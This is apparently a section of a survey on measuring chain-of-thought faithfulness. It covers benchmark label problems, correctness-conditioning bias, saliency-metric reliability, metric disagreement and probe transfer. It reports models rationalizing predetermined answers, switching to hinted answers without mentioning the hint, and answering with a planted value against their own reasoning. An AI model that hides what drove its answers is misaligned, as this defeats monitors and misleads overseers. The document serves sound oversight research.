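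The annotators were told to judge the reasoning, not whether the answer was right. But the signs of unfaithfulness they looked for included skipped steps, irrelevant justifications, unexplained reversals and nonsensical algebra, all of which are likely to be more common when a model fails to solve a problem. An annotator could follow the instructions exactly and still label reasoning as unfaithful more often when the answer is wrong.

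The association might also be real, because a hard question can cause a model both to answer wrongly and to invent a justification. On the logic questions, Shen and colleagues found that 38% of the CoTs for hard problems were unfaithful, compared with 18% for easy ones. The labels alone aren't enough to determine how much of this difference comes from the models and how much from the annotators.

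Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods and reported each one's F1. Language-model judges usually did best, but the scores of the other methods need a baseline. Among Qwen 2.5's CoTs for algebra problems, 26% were unfaithful. Flagging all of them would find every unfaithful CoT and be correct 26% of the time, for an F1 of

2 × 0.26 × 1 / (0.26 + 1) = 0.41

Six of the seven methods based on corrupted CoTs or token probabilities scored below this, from 0.21 to 0.39. The seventh, adding mistakes, scored above it at 0.59. The two judges scored 0.72 and 0.73.

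### Wrongness as a detector

In their audit of the benchmark, Angdembay and colleagues used the "detector" described earlier, which flags a CoT whenever its answer is wrong. Nobody could use it in practice on questions with unknown answers. For a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC is the average of two shares: the unfaithful CoTs that it flags and the faithful CoTs that it clears. The public release that they analyzed has different counts from the original paper, so the result depends on the version:

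| | Original paper | Release in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| AUROC of wrongness, calculated from these counts | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The earlier AUROC of 0.696 comes from the audit's main comparison, which uses 633 CoTs from the two open models. Every metric had a score for each of these CoTs.

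The number of unfaithful CoTs with right answers fell by 42% between versions, and the number of faithful ones with wrong answers rose by 49%. Labels that change this much are an unreliable standard for judging a metric, however well the annotators agreed in the end. The release's documentation also reversed the label codes for right and wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and the maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026. Anyone who had relied on it before then would have swapped the results for right and wrong answers.

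To remove the effect of accuracy, the audit then scored the detectors on right and wrong answers separately:

| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the answer | 0.696 | 0.5 (by definition) | 0.5 (by definition) |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
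| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The method in the third row uses a separate model to check whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. It performs barely better than counting the steps, which requires no understanding of them. Indeed, when Angdembay and colleagues divided the number of unsupported steps by the total number of steps, the result was close to chance for both right and wrong answers.

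None of the metrics was clearly better than chance at separating faithful from unfaithful CoTs when the answer was wrong, and most of the unfaithful CoTs in this release have wrong answers. The samples are small, so the tests could have missed a modest effect. Still, a metric that flags unfaithful CoTs mainly because their answers are wrong can't help a user tell which wrong answers have faithful CoTs.

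The judge is the clear exception. Angdembay and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the options and the full CoT, but not the right answer, and asked for an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. The judge's figures cover all 1,303 labeled CoTs. On the 633 used for the metrics, it scored 0.771 overall and 0.635 on wrong answers. It did better than wrongness alone on the same CoTs, so its score must reflect something besides accuracy. The score also partly tracks accuracy, predicting wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684.

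The judge's score of 0.679 on wrong answers is also slightly inflated. It scored between 0.60 and 0.66 on each of the four models separately. Combining the models raises the score because the judge also gets credit for distinguishing between models and subjects, not just between faithful and unfaithful CoTs from the same source.

How much the judge's score falls between right and wrong answers varies by subject. It fell only from 0.905 to 0.880 on algebra, but from 0.799 to 0.624 on logic questions. Perhaps a judge can easily detect when the steps of a calculation don't lead to the stated answer, while a bad argument about a logic puzzle looks much the same whether or not the model relied on it.

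### Why step removal ranks CoTs the wrong way

An AUROC of 0.349 is worse than having no information. The step-removal metric usually gave the higher faithfulness score to the CoT that the annotators had labeled unfaithful. For a CoT with *T* steps, it calculates

score = (1/*T*) Σ |*p*(answer | full CoT) − *p*(answer | CoT without step *i*)|

A higher score means that the answer depends on more of the steps. These were the average scores for the four groups:

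| | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

Three of the groups have similar averages, but the faithful CoTs with right answers score much lower. Angdembay and colleagues explain this by how much the answer depends on the text. A model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so deleting the step changes little. When the CoT is a rationalization written to fit a predetermined answer, the model has no solution from which to recover the step, so deleting part of the argument makes the answer less likely. On this account, the metric correctly measures dependence on the text, but the annotators were labeling something else.

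The first half of this explanation is convincing. It describes the same redundancy that let the model in the triangle example add up the sides after the tester deleted its last sentence. The second half is harder to accept, because a model that settled on its answer in advance should keep that answer when a sentence is removed. That is why researchers expected corruption metrics to detect post-hoc reasoning.

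A simpler explanation is that the model's uncertainty could cause both high step-removal scores and "unfaithful" labels. When a model is unsure, its probabilities may shift after almost any change to the text. It is also more likely to skip steps, reverse itself or argue for one option while ignoring the others, all of which the annotators treated as signs of unfaithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* reports a link between uncertainty and lower faithfulness that fits this explanation, although it used a different metric. One could test the explanation by comparing only CoTs for which the model gave its answer about the same probability before any deletion. If the inversion disappeared, uncertainty would be the likely cause.

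The audit repeated the test without human labels. The unfaithful cases were multiple-choice algebra problems that a model first got wrong. A user's hint then pointed to the right answer, and the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. The faithful cases were problems that the model had solved without a hint. Step removal again ranked the two groups in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5.

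This rules out the annotators as the only source of the inversion, but it doesn't rule out problem difficulty. The faithful CoTs all came from problems the model could solve, where a missing step should matter less, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge. Some labels are also doubtful. Llama solved 59% of the supposedly hint-dependent problems when it retried them without a hint, so the hint may not have caused all the switches.

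### Annotators as text-only judges

The annotators, like the judge, worked from text alone. They read the question, the CoT and the answer, and had no access to the model. They would have to give the same label to two models that write the same CoT for different reasons, like those in the earlier triangle example. The judge's agreement with the annotators may therefore mean only that it rates the same texts as convincing.

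The judge's instructions make it more likely to agree with the annotators. Angdembay and colleagues told it to look for rationalizations of a predetermined answer and for steps that don't support the conclusion, which are close to the signs the annotators used. An AUROC of 0.782 therefore shows that the judge can apply roughly the same criteria to the same text. Showing that it detects unfaithfulness would also require separate evidence that these criteria track what happened inside the models.

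For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using human judgments to evaluate faithfulness. They also advised against relying on correct answers provided by humans, because these encourage evaluators to reward what a model should have done instead of what it did. Both concerns apply here. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see whether each answer was right, and an expert could often have worked it out anyway.

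They offer two replies to the suspicion that their results come from the annotation process. The first is that the difference between right and wrong answers remains when they use the benchmark's faithful-or-unfaithful label instead of the four-way code that also records accuracy. This is a weak defense, because both labels come from the same annotation and agree in 95.7% of cases. The second is the experiment with hints, which didn't involve annotators. It supports the finding about step removal but doesn't help explain why the judge agrees with people.

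Angdembay and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the labels from a model's internal activity as it processed the finished CoT, and also examined whether probes trained on artificial cases carry over to the human labels. On Llama's wrong answers, where none of the metrics beat chance, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.67 on held-out CoTs. The probe's scores barely correlated with the judge's, and an average of the two did better than the judge alone.

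So the labels may correspond to something in Llama that the judge does not detect. But a model's activity while it reads a text also represents the text, so the probe may only be detecting gaps and reversals that the annotators noticed. A classifier trained on another model's representation of the text did no better than chance, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out. The probe result also comes from only 144 CoTs, and the same method found nothing reliable on Qwen's wrong answers.

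A better test of the judge would use cases in which the tester knows how the model reached its answer without reading the CoT. The hinted problems could work if the tester kept only those that the model reliably fails without the hint. If the judge did much worse on these problems than on the human labels, its agreement with people would mostly reflect the CoT's plausibility.

### Problems with known steps

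Some problems provide this kind of knowledge without a hint or a trained fault. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared two models using the process evaluations of Guan and colleagues, which consist of problems with only a few possible routes to the right answer. A model that gets the answer right must have taken one of these known routes, and a monitor then checks whether one of them appears in the CoT.

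In the triangle problem without answer options, a model needs the length of the third side to find the perimeter, so a right answer of 30 cm is evidence that it found the 13 cm somehow. If its CoT never mentions the third side, it leaves out a necessary step. Unlike a human annotator, the tester can identify this omission without judging whether the text sounds like real reasoning.

The inference requires a complete list of routes. A model may find a solution that the experts didn't think of, and then its CoT will count against it even though it describes the solution accurately. The model may also remember the answer or guess it. If it solves 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it will get about 70% right, and about one in seven of its right answers will be a guess that followed no route. Open-ended questions largely avoid the problem of correct guesses.

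Wrong answers can't be labeled this way. A model that answers 32 cm may have found the third side and then added incorrectly, or it may never have found it. The evaluation therefore uses only right answers, and the monitor should find a route in every case. This means the evaluation can measure the monitor's sensitivity (the share of these cases it detects) but not its specificity (how often it correctly finds nothing). *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) therefore reports only sensitivity for its process evaluation, while its scores for the other kinds of evaluation also account for false alarms.

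A monitor that always reports a known route would get a perfect score. Giving the monitor the routes for a different problem could catch this, because it should not find those routes in the CoT. This control would check whether the monitor reads the steps, but it wouldn't provide a labeled case of a model that reached its answer by some other route.

Developers already use these evaluations to compare models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model matches GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tasks. But if the two models solve different problems, their scores cover different sets of problems. A weaker model may answer only the easy ones correctly, where a short, clear CoT is enough.

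### Scoring only right answers

Restricting a score to right answers changes it by an amount that can be calculated exactly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, consider a test in which a tester changes something that the answer should depend on. Let *A* be 1 if the model's answer changes appropriately and 0 otherwise. Let *C* be 1 if its original answer was right and 0 otherwise. The score on all cases is the average of *A*, written E[*A*], and the score on right answers is E[*AC*]/P(*C* = 1). The difference between them is

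E[*AC*]/P(*C* = 1) − E[*A*] = (E[*AC*] − E[*A*] · P(*C* = 1)) / P(*C* = 1) = Cov(*A*, *C*)/P(*C* = 1)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if appropriate changes are more common among right answers than wrong ones. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any model.

Here is an example with 100 cases:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes appropriately | 60 | 5 |
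| Answer doesn't | 20 | 15 |

Of the 80 right answers, 60 change appropriately, for a score of 0.75. Of all 100 cases, 65 do, for a score of 0.65. The covariance between answering correctly and changing appropriately is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08, and dividing it by 0.80 gives 0.10, the difference between the two scores.

The gap is zero if every answer is right, or if right and wrong answers respond equally often. It is negative if wrong answers respond more often. Scoring only right answers therefore won't necessarily make a model look more faithful.

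Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems made of linked steps. They changed one intermediate value in each problem and used a program to calculate the new correct answer, so they could score *A* even when the model's original answer was wrong. GLM-5.3 scored 58.1% on the problems it had originally solved and 50.7% on all 1,000 problems, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the two smaller gaps could be due to chance.

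Difficulty accounts for part of the gap. GLM-5.3 did better on problems with few editable steps, both before and after the change, and scoring only its right answers gives those problems more weight. Grouping problems by their number of editable steps accounts for 43% of its gap, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. When they instead grouped the problems by how far the change moved the right answer, the grouping accounted for 27%.

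The 7.4 points do not directly estimate the bias in corruption metrics, because Pan and Pan changed the problem rather than the model's CoT, and the model attempted the new version from scratch. *A* is the model's accuracy on this second, closely related problem, and we would expect a model that solves one version to be more likely to solve the other. A metric that edits the model's own CoT could have a larger gap, a smaller one, or one in the opposite direction.

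Keeping only right answers can also discard cases that a faithfulness metric should catch. In a small separate experiment, Pan and Pan added a wrong value to the prompt and told models to rely on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered with the planted value in all 12 cases that could reveal this. In one case they describe, the model worked out the right value in its reasoning but answered with the planted one. A test restricted to right answers would exclude this case, even though the mismatch between reasoning and answer is obvious.

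Scoring only right answers can even reverse the order of two models. In one of Pan and Pan's simulations, the first model scores 0.45 on all cases and the second 0.70, but on right answers alone the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.31. Such reversals were common in the simulation only when a model that relies on its CoT almost never got the right answer without a shortcut. A much smaller reversal appears with real models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 55.5% on all cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 52.7%, but on right answers alone Flash was ahead, 58.6% to 57.9%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

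Pan and Pan also reviewed 18 papers and found several rules for selecting cases. Some analyses keep only right answers. The unlearning method of Tutek and colleagues keeps cases in which the model gives the same answer with and without its CoT. Hint experiments keep cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option. The identity applies to these rules too, if *C* stands for whether a case is kept. Scores from studies with different rules may therefore differ even if the models and the metric are the same.

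When *A* is known for every case, Pan and Pan recommend scoring all of them. This removes the effect of selection but leaves some cases hard to interpret, since a model that got the original problem wrong may get the new one right for many reasons. Reporting separate scores for right and wrong answers, as Angdembay and colleagues did, lets readers see which score is harder to interpret. In the example, the score is 0.75 for the 80 right answers and 0.25 for the 20 wrong ones, which gives a weighted average of 0.65.

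Process evaluations don't allow this, because nobody knows which route the model took when its answer was wrong. A tester can still calculate a range for the share of all CoTs that reveal the model's route. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems and the monitor finds a known route in the CoTs for 60 of those 80, the reported score is 0.75. The share for all 100 CoTs is between 0.60, if none of the 20 CoTs with wrong answers reveals the route, and 0.80, if all of them do. For a model that solves only 40 problems and gets the same score, the range is from 0.30 to 0.90.

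## Agreement between metrics and transfer to natural reasoning

A tester who doesn't know which CoTs are faithful can still learn about a metric by checking whether it gives consistent results and whether other metrics agree with it. Psychologists depend on such checks because nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety to see whether a questionnaire measured it correctly. They call a test reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures the right thing. A test can't measure anything well unless it is reliable, but a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing.

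### Reliability of saliency metrics

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) brought these ideas to saliency research. They tested the metrics that score saliency maps rather than the methods that make the maps, so their paper is the closest precedent for testing CoT metrics. They used one classifier of small color photographs, four saliency methods, 10,000 test images and, as a baseline, an edge detector that ignores the classifier.

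They examined three ways of scoring a map:

- Erase the most important pixels first, one at a time, and average the fall in the class score over all the steps. A good map gets a high value.
- Erase the least important pixels first. A good map gets a low value.
- Erase single pixels and correlate each one's importance in the map with the fall in the class score that follows.

For each metric, they asked whether it ranked the saliency methods in the same order from one image to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

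α = 1 − (observed disagreement between images) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means that the rankings might as well be random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the values for the four saliency methods, with 100 pixels erased in the first two rows:

| Metric | Erased pixels get the average color | Erased pixels get random colors |
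|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A method with the best average score may therefore do badly on a given image. Such variation doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed. If one saliency method really works better for frogs and another for ships, even a perfect metric would rank them differently from image to image.

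Adding an obviously poor method to the ranking can also raise alpha without improving how the metric ranks the other methods. When Tomsett and colleagues included the edge detector, alpha for the first metric rose from 0.37 to 0.48 because that metric consistently ranked the edge detector near the bottom. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of the reliability tests, also treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

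The metrics also ranked the methods differently. Gradient × input was one of the best methods when the most important pixels were removed first and the worst when the least important were removed first. The edge detector doesn't use the classifier at all, yet it was among the best on the second metric, which is meant to measure faithfulness to the classifier. It scored well because it gives little importance to large areas of uniform color, and painting over those areas removes little information useful for classification.

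Scores from the two erasure orders had a positive rank correlation across images, as high as 0.77 for SHAP. If the calculation used the raw values, this is a bad sign, because a good map should score high in one order and low in the other. The correlation is probably positive because some images lose their class score after almost any erasure, which raises both values regardless of the map. Uncertain answers may affect scores from removing CoT steps in the same way.

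Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one classifier and recommend that users repeat the checks on their own model and data.

### Disagreement between CoT metrics

The saliency work did not need to repeat the same test, since its classifier and saliency methods always gave the same output for the same input. CoT metrics do need repeated tests, because a model may write a different CoT each time. Results from adding mistakes and paraphrasing also depend on how a second model rewrites the text.

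Another way to check consistency is to change the judge. Young used two classifiers to detect hint mentions in twelve models' reasoning, and the resulting rankings of the models had a rank correlation of 0.67. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so the two rankings could be nearly the same or barely related.

Different metrics often disagree on the same explanation. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, two yes-or-no metrics disagreed on an average of 48% of explanations for a set of commonsense questions, about as often as two coin flips would. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate was 54%. Some of the disagreement arose because one metric was more lenient and accepted 131 explanations that the other rejected. But the stricter metric also accepted 37 that the lenient one rejected, which a difference in threshold on a shared scale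 cannot explain.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used filler tokens and unlearning to score CoTs that had failed the hint test. For every task and hint, unlearning found a faithful step in at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B CoTs it could score. Gemma-3-4B did better than Llama on filler tokens but worse on unlearning. If both metrics measured the same property with some random error, they should at least have agreed on which model had more of it.

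Such disagreement means that the metrics can't all be measuring the same thing accurately, but it doesn't show that any particular metric is bad. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) study explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. They show that two common metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much the prediction weakens when the model sees only the chosen words, and comprehensiveness measures how much it weakens when those words are removed.

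Suppose a classifier gives the review "A superb cast, never dull, with a wonderful score" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The other numbers are also invented:

| Chosen word | Probability from this word alone | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Probability without this word | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| never | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

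The word "superb" is enough for a positive verdict, but it isn't necessary, because "wonderful" can replace it. "Never" means little alone, but removing it leaves a review that describes the film as dull. Both metrics are accurate about the classifier, but one measures whether a word is sufficient for the verdict and the other measures whether it is necessary.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general definition of faithfulness leaves a tester to choose how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which inputs to compare when testing that claim, and how to combine the results. Better reliability can't settle these choices, because a metric may consistently test the wrong claim. Someone who wants to shorten a CoT needs to know which steps the answer depends on, while someone looking for a hidden hint needs to know what the text leaves out.

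### Training a model toward one metric

Two metrics can correlate merely because of the questions, for example if both give higher scores on hard ones. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* avoids this problem with FaithMATE, a framework that changes the model and keeps the questions the same.

FaithMATE samples several CoTs for each question and scores them with one metric. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring CoT or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Finally, it measures how the other metrics changed:

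transfer from metric *i* to metric *j* = (score on *j* after training toward *i*) − (score on *j* before training)

The experiment used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). The middle columns below show how often another corruption metric improved, out of 18 combinations of metric, model and training method. If scores had moved up or down at random, about nine would have improved.

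| Metric used for training | Others improved, OpenBookQA | Others improved, LogiQA | Average gain on unlearning, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 12 | 13 | 0.033 |
| Filler tokens | 12 | 12 | 0.040 |
| Adding mistakes | 7 | 14 | 0.010 |
| Paraphrasing | 14 | 12 | 0.021 |

Gains transferred more often than not, but those from training on the adding-mistakes metric transferred least often on one dataset and most often on the other. Training on this metric also lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because adding mistakes rewards a model for reacting to changes in its CoT, while paraphrasing rewards it for not reacting. A perfect model would react only to changes in meaning, but training may just make the model react more to any change.

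The link with unlearning was stronger. Training toward a corruption metric improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training toward unlearning improved the other scores (the four corruption metrics and CC-SHAP) in 47 of 55. On OpenBookQA, training toward the filler-token metric raised the unlearning score about 83% as much as training on that score directly. The gains are small, since even direct training raised the score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

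Metrics can also improve together because they share a confound. Early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes are all calculated as *p* − *p′*, where *p* is the answer's probability after the full CoT and *p′* is its probability after the CoT is altered. If training raises *p* from 0.70 to 0.80 and doesn't change any *p′*, all three scores rise by 0.10. The full CoT now increases the answer's probability more, but a rationalization with the same effect would raise the scores in the same way.

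The qualitative results fit this account. The FaithMATE paper attributes the gains shared by several corruption metrics mostly to better agreement between the reasoning and the final answer. In its example, a model was asked for a good way to improve health. Before training, its CoT gave reasons against a spa trip, but its final answer was the spa trip. After training, the CoT gave reasons for the trip. This is an improvement in consistency, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

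Unlearning doesn't use *p*, so its agreement with the corruption metrics is better evidence, but the agreement could still have a common cause. A model that became less sure of its answers without a CoT would change them more easily after unlearning, and would also lose more confidence when a tester replaced its CoT with dots. Reporting the model's confidence with and without the CoT, before and after training, would help test this explanation.

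### From constructed cases to human labels

Agreement on one set of cases also doesn't show that a result holds for other cases. Angdembay and colleagues tested this by training detectors on constructed cases of unfaithfulness and applying them to the human-labeled chains of thought in FaithCoT-Bench.

Their detectors were linear probes. The model reads a question and a finished CoT, and the tester records its internal activity at the last position of the text. After compressing this activity to 50 numbers, *h*, the probe calculates

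probability of unfaithful = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the weighted sum plus *b* into a number between 0 and 1. A probe this simple can succeed only if a roughly linear boundary separates the model's activations for the two groups of CoTs. Its success doesn't show that the model uses the difference between the groups when it answers.

Angdembay and colleagues built their training cases in two ways. For instructed rationalizations, they gave the model the right answer to a math problem and asked for convincing reasoning that led to it. The faithful cases were problems the model had solved itself. The hint cases were those described earlier, in which the model switched to a hinted right answer without mentioning the hint. The probe's input excluded both the instruction and the hint.

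Probes easily learned to recognize instructed rationalizations. On held-out examples, the AUROC was 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.81 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the method found a significant signal in all seven models tested. The same probes did much worse on the human labels. The table gives the average AUROC over all layers, which avoids picking the luckiest layer:

| Probe trained on | Tested on human labels for | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
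|---|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned hints in math problems | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| Unmentioned hints in math problems | Right answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |
| Instructed rationalizations | Wrong answers | 0.431 | – |
| Instructed rationalizations | Right answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |

Only the 0.616 is significantly better than chance. The researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times, and 1.7% of the shuffles gave a result this good. Correcting for the planned tests on two models raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.034. When they took the hint cases from logic questions instead, the pattern reversed, and the probes transferred for Qwen (0.553) but not for Llama. They treat that result as exploratory.

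Two controls make the Llama result more convincing. A probe given only the questions scored 0.413 on the human labels, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. A classifier trained on another model's representation of the text scored 0.476. But the hint cases all end in right answers, while Angdembay and colleagues' probe worked on CoTs with wrong ones. They suggest that both groups may contain reasoning that didn't produce the model's answer, but they haven't identified what the two groups share.

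Cases where a model is instructed to justify an answer are clean and easy to produce and detect, but a developer could train a detector that works very well on them and is useless elsewhere. A model following this instruction may be in a recognizable state that has little to do with ordinary rationalization.

### The human labels as a target

A failure to transfer could also come from the labels. Shen and colleagues' annotators classified about 42% of the unfaithful CoTs as post-hoc reasoning and 58% as "spurious reasoning chains", which have gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness, at 24%, but a detector of rationalization need not flag a CoT whose only flaw is a skipped step.

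The fairest target for the instructed cases is therefore the CoTs that annotators judged unfaithful despite their correct answers. Llama had only 26 of these, so an AUROC of 0.557 is compatible with either no transfer or a modest amount. It is safer to conclude that no signal was detected than that none exists.

The annotators saw only the text, so even a probe that detected hidden influences perfectly could score badly against their labels. The labels for the hint cases are more reliable, although many of those switches may have happened by chance. When the researchers kept only the Llama problems that the model failed on two further attempts, 47 of 185 hint cases remained. The probe's average AUROC on the human labels hardly changed (0.596), but with so little training data it was no longer statistically significant.

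### Models and tasks in the validations

Most of the evidence for and against CoT metrics comes from open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, and some comes from smaller ones. Model sizes were 7 and 9 billion parameters for the main diagnosticity results, 3 billion for TRACE's main comparison, and 1.7 to 9 billion for Wang and colleagues' experiments. The tasks are mostly multiple-choice questions or short puzzles.

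These choices depend partly on what the metrics require. Corruption metrics need a small set of possible answers so that a change is clear, and continuous scores need the probability of each answer. The tester must also be able to replace the CoT before the model answers. Unlearning requires access to the model's weights. According to the FaithMATE paper, it is also hard to apply to math and code, because making a model forget a number or an operator in one step may disrupt unrelated problems.

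Closed models usually don't allow this much access. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes a metric that tests whether steps are necessary and sufficient, using only ordinary access through a provider's interface. Hint experiments and text-only judges can also work this way if the interface returns the model's actual CoT and not a summary.

### Larger reasoning models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), in *Reasoning Theater*. At many points in each CoT, they tried to predict the model's final answer by probing its internal activations, by forcing it to answer early, and by having another language model read the text so far.

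On general-knowledge questions, the probe and early answering could often predict the answer from the start, long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, all three improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. Some of the reader's delay came from its instructions, which were to answer only if the text supported an answer.

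An early prediction doesn't prove that the rest of the CoT was for show. On a question about Python, the probe was 90% confident in one option until the CoT mentioned a difference between Python 2 and Python 3 and the model changed its answer. Reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking were about half as frequent in DeepSeek-R1's CoTs on general questions when the probe was highly confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045).

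Methods that work on short CoTs may also need changes for long ones. Ordinary linear probes on single positions performed near chance here, so Boppana and colleagues used probes that learn which positions in the text to weight most. The probes in the transfer experiment were applied to completed CoTs and had a different task, so the two results don't conflict, but a tester can't assume the same probe will work partway through a long CoT.

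How closely early answering agreed with the probe depended on model size. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's accuracy rose during the CoT while the accuracy of forced answers stayed about the same. The interrupted model had the information but didn't use it, perhaps because the forced-answer prompt was unlike its normal output. The gap was narrower in larger models. Early answering may therefore make a small model's answer look dependent on the rest of the CoT when the model already had the answer.

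Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models with up to 235 billion parameters to write CoTs that help a reader predict their answers to changed questions. In one setting, the reader saw a prompt with a hint and had to predict the answer without it. The score was

√(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

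so a model couldn't do well by blaming the hint every time. Training raised this score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS. For general variations on a question, a separate training run raised the reader's accuracy by only about 2 points. The improvement with hints also didn't extend to hints that argued against an option instead of for one. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, though they gained more from it.

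Some results exist for large models, but they don't validate the corruption metrics at that size. The small-model results would carry over only if the questions were about as hard for the large model as for the small one, because a stronger model can answer more of them without its CoT. The ranking of metrics would also have to stay the same, which it didn't across model sizes in Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark.

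Repeated steps are a problem mainly in long CoTs. A model may work out a result, check it and state it again, so deleting one copy of the step may not change the answer. An unchanged answer is evidence against the CoT's faithfulness only if the test found and altered every copy. Testers could measure how much this matters by training matched models that admit or hide a hint, as Turpin and colleagues did, and varying model size and CoT length.
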